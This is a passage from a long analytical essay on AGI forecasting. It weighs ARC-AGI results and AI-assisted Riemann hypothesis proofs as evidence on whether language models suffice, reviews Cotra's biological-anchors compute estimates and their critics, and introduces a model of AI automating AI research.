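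One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes replied that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, had stayed unproved despite a $1 million prize. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model proved it. Byrnes's point still holds, because many able people had missed the proof for a very long time. But he also expected language models to matter no more to the discovery of the next approach than other research tools, such as search engines, and the proof makes that harder to believe. If language models did find the brain's algorithm, they would have been enough for automated research but not for superintelligence, an outcome that falls within the 35-point gap between Greenblatt's estimates.

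### Limits that language models have passed

People who expect language models to suffice often cite earlier predictions that these models would fail. In a January 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no model trained on text alone would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody bothers to write such things down. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. Developers have also trained models to solve puzzles designed to be too hard for them.

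This record is a good reason to distrust predictions that language models will never pass a particular narrow test. It is weaker evidence about *p*, because a model can pass a test without having the general ability the test was meant to reveal. Critics also naturally choose tests that current models fail, so a long series of passed tests would occur whether progress ended at AGI or short of it. And the claim that language models will never reach AGI can't be disproved until one of them does.

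Marcus's record has the opposite problem. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he writes that he has always said scaling would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". That is true on most definitions of AGI, but even if scaling were eventually to succeed, it would have been true every year until then.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests come closer than most to measuring the disputed abilities. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge, so they measure how well a system learns something new from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions, so the player has to explore to find out the rules and the goal.

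ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported these results:

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025, at release | Best public models | Below 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, at release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
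| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, carries out its moves and manages its record of what has happened. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize published both Astra scores on the same day, so the 37-point gap between them does not reflect progress over time.

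The gap matters to the argument about continual learning because Astra's ability to learn a new game depended heavily on how the surrounding software handled its memory. A critic who had seen only the 62.7% result might have blamed the network for failures that ordinary engineering could fix. This should raise *p* a little, because better context management doesn't require a successor architecture.

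However, a short game is very different from a year in a job. The game gives quick feedback and has a definite goal, and its whole history may fit in the model's context. The scores also don't show how much of the gain came from better general learning and how much from developers' practice with this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The 99.9% score belongs to a combination of model and software, not to the model alone, so the 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

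### Research mathematics in October and November 2026

An open problem in mathematics is a tougher test of originality than a puzzle, because nobody knows the answer in advance. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, who had not expected to see a proof in his lifetime.

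The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at points in the complex plane whose real part is exactly 1/2, apart from a set of well-understood exceptions. If it is true, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1.

Other mathematicians have since independently checked parts of OpenAI's October work in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several of these efforts. Alex Kontorovich wrote a direct Lean proof that none of the zeros has a real part above 11/12. Others formalised refinements of a stronger OpenAI result that lowers the limit to 7/8.

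These checks do not cover everything that OpenAI released. OpenAI had published a Lean proof about the Calderón problem, the question of whether measurements at an object's surface determine its conductivity inside. According to *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem*, that proof established a different theorem from the smooth anisotropic one named in the title. Anyone counting solved problems has to check exactly which statement each proof establishes.

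On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper explaining the argument. The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

The certification is based on four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*,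 the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time.

The proof is therefore about as secure as a new mathematical result can be, though few people yet understand it. To award the prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Many news reports said Claude had also written a 250,000-page explanation, but Alpöge later said this figure was a joke.

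Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for an easier counterpart of the hypothesis. One of Stepanov's techniques does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, then went beyond Alpöge's areas of expertise. He wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. In his account, he chose the direction and Claude did much of the hardest technical work.

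Nobody yet knows how original the proof is. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Keating told the Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas people had toyed with before, but at first glance the November proof seemed to have "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much of it was new theory and how much relied on existing techniques.

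Whether Claude combined known tools or developed new theory matters less for automated research than for mathematics. If it only combined known tools, then that approach can achieve much more than many mathematicians had assumed, and plenty of AI research works that way. If it developed new theory, it did something that many critics thought language models could not do, and *p* should rise for superintelligence as well.

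The main weakness of this evidence is that mathematics in Lean suits current training methods unusually well. A program can check whether each step is valid with little computation and near certainty. Much of AI research also produces a score, but an experiment may take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and no program can reliably judge whether a research question is worth asking. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

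Secrecy also makes *p* harder to estimate. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI companies no longer publish full designs of their leading models, so outsiders assume that these systems are still transformers trained in the familiar stages. They are probably right, but if a company had changed a system's architecture without disclosing it, that system's results would not be evidence for *p*.

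Other claims from November deserve less weight for now. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a proposed quantum theory of gravity, produced with GPT-6 Astra, that physicists have not verified and are contesting. Anthropic released a Lean-checked proof about the complexity of algebraic calculations. According to its paper, only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements match the mathematical claims, so those statements lacked the human vetting that the statement of the Riemann hypothesis had received.

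### Failures that persist

Other evidence from the same months points in the opposite direction. For example, models designed AI evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This is a small sample from one organisation, but it is more directly relevant to research automation than a proof in number theory, because designing informative experiments is part of AI research.

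Models are also poor at explaining their own discoveries. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians are frustrated with how AI explains its arguments, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said of the Riemann proof that "we just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge described his Lean code as full of garbage. According to VentureBeat, a much shorter version of about 76,000 lines has since passed independent checks, and readable explanations have begun to appear, so the proof was initially obscure partly because of haste. Still, a research group needs to know why a result holds before it can build on it, and a system that leaves people to work that out has not fully automated research.

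Byrnes proposes a harder test, in which an AI must write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. In 2025 he judged that AI was nowhere near passing it. The test is useful because the task is long, data is scarce and feedback is unclear, but it is much too strict as a measure of automated research. A model could do all the work of an AI laboratory and still be unable to run a restaurant chain, so failing the test should lower *p* for broadly defined AGI but barely change *p* for automated research.

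### What researchers and company leaders say

The best-known survey on this question appears in a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were from universities.

This result is the share of people who gave a certain answer, so it does not mean that *p* is 24%. Someone who answers "unlikely" might have 10% or 40% in mind. The question's wording is also narrower than the definition of current architectures, so a respondent could think that scaling would fail by itself but succeed with new training stages. The survey predates every score in the table above except the first.

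About half of the researchers in Cybernews's October 2026 poll said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The drop from 76% in the earlier poll doesn't establish a trend, because the polls asked different people different questions. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, the sampling error would be about ten percentage points in either direction.

Opinion also varies by community. Byrnes guesses, from his own impression, that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. If he is even roughly right, a forecaster who talks mainly to safety researchers will hear a very different consensus from the one in the AAAI report. Neither group has a good enough track record on this question to justify simply adopting its view.

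Statements from AI companies are harder to interpret because the companies have so much money at stake. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go and that these models would reach AGI. Yet in March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". He expected it to improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on the LSTM, an older recurrent network.

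Marcus presented the remark as a concession that AGI requires a major breakthrough, and contrasted it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But the two statements are compatible. Altman had been asked which undervalued area of AI might suddenly take off, and he answered that a better architecture exists and that people should use AI to help look for it. He did not say that language models cannot reach AGI without one.

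LSTMs also improved with scale, but more slowly than transformers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing LSTMs with transformers brought a 352-fold efficiency gain at a typical 2023 training budget. A second gain of this size could make AGI far cheaper to build, even if transformers could also reach it at greater expense. It would lower *p* only if the new architecture arrived before language models reached AGI. Altman's remark is therefore evidence that a new architecture could compete with language models to reach AGI first, but it is hardly any evidence that language models will fail to reach it.

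### Arriving at a value

Greenblatt's estimates are a convenient starting point because they separate the two events. Removing the 2035 condition gave a *p* for automated research of between 41% and 54%, so a forecaster might begin at 50% for the state of knowledge in mid-2025 and then revise it for later evidence. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if language models suffice / probability of the evidence if they don't)

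The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A high benchmark score raises it only to the extent that the score would have been surprising if language models were going to fall short. Someone who expects them to fail because they lack judgement or continual learning would still have predicted progress in mathematics that can be checked automatically, though probably not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. The ARC-AGI scores and the mathematics results also reflect many of the same improvements in training, so they should not count as independent evidence. The persistent failures lower the ratio.

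A net likelihood ratio of about 3 seems reasonable for the evidence since mid-2025. It turns even odds into 3 to 1, or a *p* of 75% for automated research. A ratio of 1.5 would give 60%, and a ratio of 6 would give 86%. The starting point matters as much, because a forecaster who sided with the AAAI majority and began at 30% would reach 56% with a ratio of 3.

Greenblatt's figures implied a 46% chance that language models would reach superintelligence once they had automated research. The results of 2026 provide little evidence about that step, because no system has yet automated research. Multiplying the 75% estimate for automated research by 46% gives about a 35% chance that language models reach superintelligence. This estimate is much less certain than the one for automated research, and anything from 15% to 60% is defensible.

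## Estimating how much computing power is needed

If current architectures suffice, the date of the event depends on when developers can train a large enough model. The calculation needs three quantities: the training compute that the event requires (*R*), the compute of the largest training run so far (*C*), and the factor by which effective compute grows each year (*g*). With *R* and *C* stated at the same year's level of algorithmic efficiency, the wait is:

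years = log₁₀(*R* / *C*) / log₁₀(*g*)

The numerator is the gap in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is the number of orders of magnitude developers cross in a year. Past training runs give reasonable estimates of *C* and *g*. Nobody can measure *R* before the event, so forecasters have usually based their estimates of it on the human brain.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and asked when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. Computers reached his figure in 2008, but AGI did not arrive. Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run a finished mind, and training a neural network takes far more computation than running it.

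### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added an estimate of the computing power needed for training in a report on when transformative AI would arrive. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Astral Codex Ten's review of the report, explains her calculation step by step.

Cotra began with an estimate by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The middle of this range comes from multiplying about 10¹⁵ synapses by about one spike per second and about one operation per spike. Comparisons between evolved and engineered systems suggested that AI would use computation somewhat less efficiently than the brain, so she assumed that a human-level model would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At ten operations per parameter, it would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, compared with about 10¹¹ for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language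 model at the time.

Scaling laws from earlier machine-learning projects then gave the compute needed to train such a model. The answer depends on the horizon, which in Cotra's report means how long the model must act before it finds out how well it did. A slot machine gives feedback in a second, but the founder of a company may wait ten years. Cotra didn't know which horizon human-level work requires, so she used three, each a thousand times as expensive as the one before. She added three anchors that estimate training compute in other ways:

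| Anchor | What training has to match | FLOP at 2020 efficiency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback in hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback in years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Lifetime | The computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
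| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Genome | A learning system with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights in the review add up to 90%. The lifetime anchor is the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each. She treated every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes vastly outnumber other animals.

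To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra first projected algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower halving time of two to three years because, she reasoned, researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built.

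She also expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost about $10 quadrillion. If better algorithms and cheaper chips each halved the cost every 2.5 years, ten years of progress would reduce it 256-fold, to about $39 trillion.

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, up to about 1% of GDP. Each anchor gives a date when the falling cost of the required computing power would fit within this rising budget. Weighing the anchors together, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100.

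### Architecture and breakthroughs in the model

Cotra put 65% of her weight on anchors that use neural network scaling laws to convert the brain's computation into training compute. These anchors are based on one enormous network that learns by trial and error in a single run. Cotra thought transformative AI was more likely to come from many interacting systems, but she treated the single run as a central estimate because it seemed too demanding in some respects and not demanding enough in others.

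She distinguished incremental algorithmic progress, which steadily improves existing designs, from breakthroughs, which make feasible a task that would otherwise take an astronomical amount of compute. She also argued that ideas and compute can replace each other. Someone with no idea how to build an intelligent machine could, with an enormous amount of compute, simulate evolution until one appeared. Knowing how to build the machine gets the same result with less compute, so on this view a breakthrough is a very large reduction in the compute needed.

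This argument allows for a new architecture in principle, but it doesn't help predict when one would arrive. If the computing power required halves smoothly every two to three years, it never drops suddenly by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster who expects such a drop has to add it, either by giving more weight to the anchors that require less compute or by modelling the new architecture separately.

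Epoch AI, a research organisation, later estimated *R* by extrapolating scaling laws to the point where a model's output would be indistinguishable from a person's over long pieces of work. This method, called the Direct Approach, avoids the doubtful comparison with biology but makes *R* depend entirely on the architecture.

### What the growth figures showed

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's assumptions with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. The comparison included Davidson's 2023 model, which added the speed-up from AI doing AI research and moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, because training compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year.

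Both forecasters were close on spending and chip prices. Their main error was expecting efficiency to rise by about 30% a year when it rose by 200%. On a log scale, this explains about three quarters of the shortfall. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input of the model's four main ones. AlexNet was a poor guide because matching it had become easy and most of the efficiency gains had already been made, whereas developers of leading models still had many left to find.

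The error has a large effect when the gap in compute is large. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, ten orders of magnitude less than the medium-horizon anchor. Closing that gap takes 18 years if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and less than ten if it grows 10.7-fold, so the date moves from 2038 to 2030.

The choice of anchors mattered less. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates. In the 2022 review, changing the weights, cutting maximum spending to a tenth and adjusting several other inputs moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065, though some of those changes offset each other. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had pointed out that Cotra's final distribution was too narrow because she used single values for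 the price trend and for algorithmic progress.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because models in METR's tests have completed tasks that take people hours. This confuses METR's "horizon", which is how long a task takes a person, with Cotra's, which is how long a model waits for feedback in training. A model that learns from quick feedback may still manage long tasks. A better test of the anchor will come soon. At the rates in Epoch's data, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, and one more year of growth would take the largest run past the anchor's 10³⁰ FLOP.

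In 2025, John Crox reran Davidson's model using Epoch's data and changed two inputs, which moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. The new growth rates alone moved it to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten presents the 2030 date as the result of correcting those rates.

He also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², measured at 2022 efficiency. He judged that late-2024 systems could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he kept Davidson's estimate that about six orders of magnitude separate 1% automation from 100%. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. Crox's aggressive, central and conservative scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of about 2030.

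The second change made the forecast much more dependent on current architectures. Davidson, like Cotra, had derived his compute requirement from biology, whereas Crox derived his from the performance of language models. Crox assumed that language models would reach the forecast level of capability with more effective compute, so his date applies only if they can.

### Objections to biological anchors

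In December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach of estimating an AI's computing needs from the brain's. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that AIs and brains would differ as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy, so the brain's computation gives no information about how much an AI would need.

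Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied that power consumption would be a reasonable guide if AI had steadily improved with it and had become roughly as capable as an insect when it used as much power as one. Computation did seem to have that kind of record. His reply has grown stronger since then, because models have kept improving as effective compute has increased. But this improvement doesn't show that models will match people when they use as much compute as the brain.

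Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would come from a method nobody yet knew, not from a more efficient version of existing ones. He tested Cotra's halving time against the past and found it implied that researchers using only pre-2017 methods could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice the compute. The evidence on recurrent networks supports him, since Gundlach and colleagues estimated that LSTMs needed about 77 times as much compute as transformers even at 2017 training budgets. A smooth trend can be accurate on average across several such changes and still be badly wrong about any one of them.

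Other researchers thought compute would still determine the rate of progress. In a discussion that *Biological Anchors* summarises, Carl Shulman argued that researchers generally find new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with them. Mark Xu added that each algorithm improves with compute only up to a point, and that a new algorithm mainly moves that point further out.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, offered evidence from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. But software mattered more for reaching the playing strength of 2015, which the old programs could hardly reach on any hardware. Better hardware may therefore explain when a new method becomes practical, but someone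 still has to invent it.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model mostly amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, the world can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate evolution. Nostalgebraist also noted briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved most wrong, rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

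Karnofsky agreed with many of the criticisms. He thought nobody would build transformative AI by the brute-force method Cotra costed, so he treated her model as a rough bound on the date. Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford to train networks ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He gave it a 50% chance by 2060, about two in three by 2100 and at least 10% by 2036.

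Cotra's model depends less on the architecture when it is read as an upper bound on the arrival date of transformative AI, because cheap compute helps almost any kind of learning system. But if transformative AI requires a new idea that abundant compute doesn't help anyone find, it could arrive after every date the model gives.

In its 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten concluded that Cotra had been mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress, and that there had been no paradigm shift like the one Yudkowsky predicted. It gave Yudkowsky credit for a different argument, that AGI would come before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find a better method in the meantime.

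Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the shift had happened in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. They also thought that a method with such a misleading headline date deserved little credit. Some argued that the computation in nematodes, which the evolution anchor counts, has no bearing on how people evolved, so anyone willing to include it could not be trusted on the other anchors.

The defenders are partly right about 2024, because long reasoning moved computation from training to answering, which Cotra's model did not track. But this was only a rung 2 change, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted an algorithm that would use computing power in a completely different way.

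Nobody can score Cotra's median date of 2052 yet, but data since 2020 have refuted one of her inputs, and correcting it makes the date look decades too late. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but he deliberately gave no probability distribution, so his forecast can't be scored in the same way. An advantage of Cotra's model is that readers can replace the faulty input and recalculate.

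### A worked example

Suppose an event requires 10³⁰ FLOP at 2025 efficiency, and the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶. The training run figure is realistic for 2025. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The required computing power is 2,000 times that of the largest training run, or 3.3 orders of magnitude more. If the computing power of the largest run grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, developers reach the requirement in 3.2 years, in 2028. If it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, they need 5.9 years, until about the end of 2030.

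The 10³⁰ figure is an assumption. If the true requirement is 10³³, the wait becomes 6.1 years at the faster rate and 11.3 at the slower one. Each extra order of magnitude adds about one year when growth is fast and almost two when it is slow. While growth stays fast, even large disagreements about *R* change the date by only a few years.

The growth of algorithmic efficiency is also uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The data suggest that it falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on the method of averaging. The overall estimate for the coming year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. If training compute also grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the wait in the example ranges from 1.2 to 3.9 years over this interval.

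However, catch-up progress measures how little computing power developers need to match a level that an earlier model has already reached. They can learn from that model's outputs and copy its methods, but no such model exists for a level that nobody has reached. A forecaster who applies the catch-up rate to AGI will probably expect it too soon, so Epoch's threefold rate is a safer central value.

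### If a successor needs far less compute

The calculation assumes that future systems will improve with compute roughly as language models do. Byrnes rejects this assumption, and guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that a successor modelled on the brain could be trained to human level, and then run, on about one consumer gaming GPU. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. If the largest runs of that year took around 10²⁵ FLOP, the successor would need around 10²², a hundred times less than even Cotra's lifetime anchor. Byrnes bases this guess on his views about which computations the brain performs, and other researchers dispute many of those views.

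If he is right, compute stopped being the obstacle years ago, and the missing piece is the algorithm. The largest run in the worked example is 50,000 times bigger than his requirement, so the formula gives a negative number of years. Forecasters could then learn almost nothing about the date from the growth of data centres, and should look instead at research on new learning algorithms and at progress in neuroscience. Even an abrupt end to that growth would hardly delay such a system, and tens of thousands of groups could afford to train one.

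Replying to Byrnes's essay, Greenblatt argued that the first working version of any new approach would be far from the best one. He imagined an early version that needs a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, though it already outperforms them at certain tasks. He expected somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

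Greenblatt's rough figure for a human lifetime is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so his early, inefficient version would take 3 × 10²⁶, slightly less than the largest run in the worked example. He estimated that a lifetime's worth of compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, the early version would cost about $200 million. Many laboratories can afford experiments at the scale of a human lifetime, but few can afford one a thousand times larger.

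Greenblatt thinks compute trends still matter after a change of architecture, because they help determine when developers will have enough compute for the first, inefficient version. Progress could then depend on how quickly a developer expands its clusters or the world makes chips. But his factor of a thousand is only an illustration. If the first version were a million times less efficient than the brain, it would need 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and developers would have to wait for it much as in the example.

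Past algorithmic advances partly support Greenblatt's view. In an article for Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so researchers could not simply discover them in small models and scale them up. The transformer fits this pattern, because its advantage over recurrent networks grows with scale. But researchers have done most of their recent work in large data centres, so they have mostly found the kinds of advance that can be found there. The historical record therefore provides little evidence about an algorithm that works on one GPU, which would be a different kind of discovery.

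Byrnes answered that a brain-like system would do nothing impressive until it was almost complete, so nobody would have a reason to build a huge, inefficient version. Another commenter objected that evolution had to build the brain through small changes, each useful when it appeared, which suggests that a partial copy would be useful too. A third compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it from simpler working machines, but someone who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is added.

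Greenblatt's position seems more likely, because most technologies work badly before they work well, and developers with spare data centres have a strong incentive to use them. But Byrnes's scenario still deserves some weight. For a successor, *R* could be anywhere from about 10²² FLOP to more than 10²⁹. Compute trends help to predict the date only if *R* is near the top of that range.

### Limits on growth around 2030

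Training compute can't grow 3.6 times a year indefinitely. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. A leading developer can outpace the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If it starts with 10% of the total and grows 3.6 times a year while the total grows 2.5 times, it will hold half of the world's AI compute after about four and a half years. Beyond that point, top developers' growth depends much more directly on total production, as Epoch AI notes in an article on how little of this compute they now use.

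Faster production would require much more spending. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, spending must grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year to keep compute growing by a factor of 2.5. Within four years, annual spending would reach about $10 trillion, close to a tenth of the world's economic output.

Revenue is the best argument that investment can continue for some time. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Few companies of this size have grown so fast. But these revenues are a small fraction of the spending, so investors are paying for future growth.

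Physical limits come at about the same time. Crox estimated that a shortage of electricity would begin to constrain single training runs at around 10²⁹ FLOP, shortages of chips and data at around 10³⁰, and communication delays inside data centres at around 10³¹. If the largest run grows 3.6 times a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, it would reach the electricity limit in 2029 and the chip and data limits around the end of 2030. These estimates are rough, and developers can partly avoid the electricity limit by training across several sites.

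Growth may also be uneven before then. Epoch expects no data centre to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's updates. Some recent progress also came from a rapid increase in the compute for reinforcement learning from a low base, which developers can't repeat. Epoch AI recounts that in early 2025, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said they could not keep up this pace for more than a year or two. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of a developer's compute, its compute can grow only as fast as the total.

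A slowdown matters more when the gap is larger. The table below assumes that effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2025. In the last column, growth slows in 2030 to a factor of 2.1 a year. Better chips with flat spending contribute a factor of 1.4, and algorithms contribute a factor of 1.5, the slow rate that Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply for refinements to the transformer.

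| Requirement at 2025 efficiency | Date with fast growth throughout | Date with a slowdown from 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2028 | 2028 |
| 10³³ FLOP | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2034 | 2043 |

A forecaster who thinks that language models suffice and that the compute requirement is modest can ignore the slowdown, because they expect the event to happen before the slowdown starts. If the requirement is large, the slowdown delays the event by nine years. Forecasts that rely on current architectures should therefore put much of their probability before the early 2030s. If the event hasn't happened by then, each later year brings a smaller chance of it because effective compute is growing much more slowly.

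A slowdown would affect a successor less than language models. On Byrnes's view, a successor needs no more compute than a hobbyist can buy, and on Greenblatt's, it could use the data centres that companies have already built for language models. Slower growth would reduce the money for all research, but it would also give a successor more time to arrive before language models bring about the forecast event.

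## Estimating how far AI will automate AI research

An AI system that does AI research can help build its own replacement. If it finds a way to train models with half the computation, the same data centre can train a more capable model, which takes over more of the research and finds the next improvement sooner. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example because AI speeds up AI research.

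Forecasters need to estimate how far AI will automate AI research whether or not language models suffice, because that automation could speed up either improvements to them or the search for a successor.

### The feedback loop as an equation

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a deliberately simple model of the loop in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its main equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

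S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

- *S* is the efficiency of the algorithms, and S′ is how fast it rises.
- *L* is the amount of human research labour.
- *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- *C* is compute, which researchers need to run experiments.
- α and ζ set how much extra research comes from extra labour and extra compute.
- β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

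The model divides *L* by 1 − *f* because people work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI does half the tasks, the same staff can finish the other half twice as fast. At 90% automation they can finish the remaining tasks ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times as fast. The remaining human work always limits the overall speedup, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

A second equation closes the loop by making *f* depend on effective compute:

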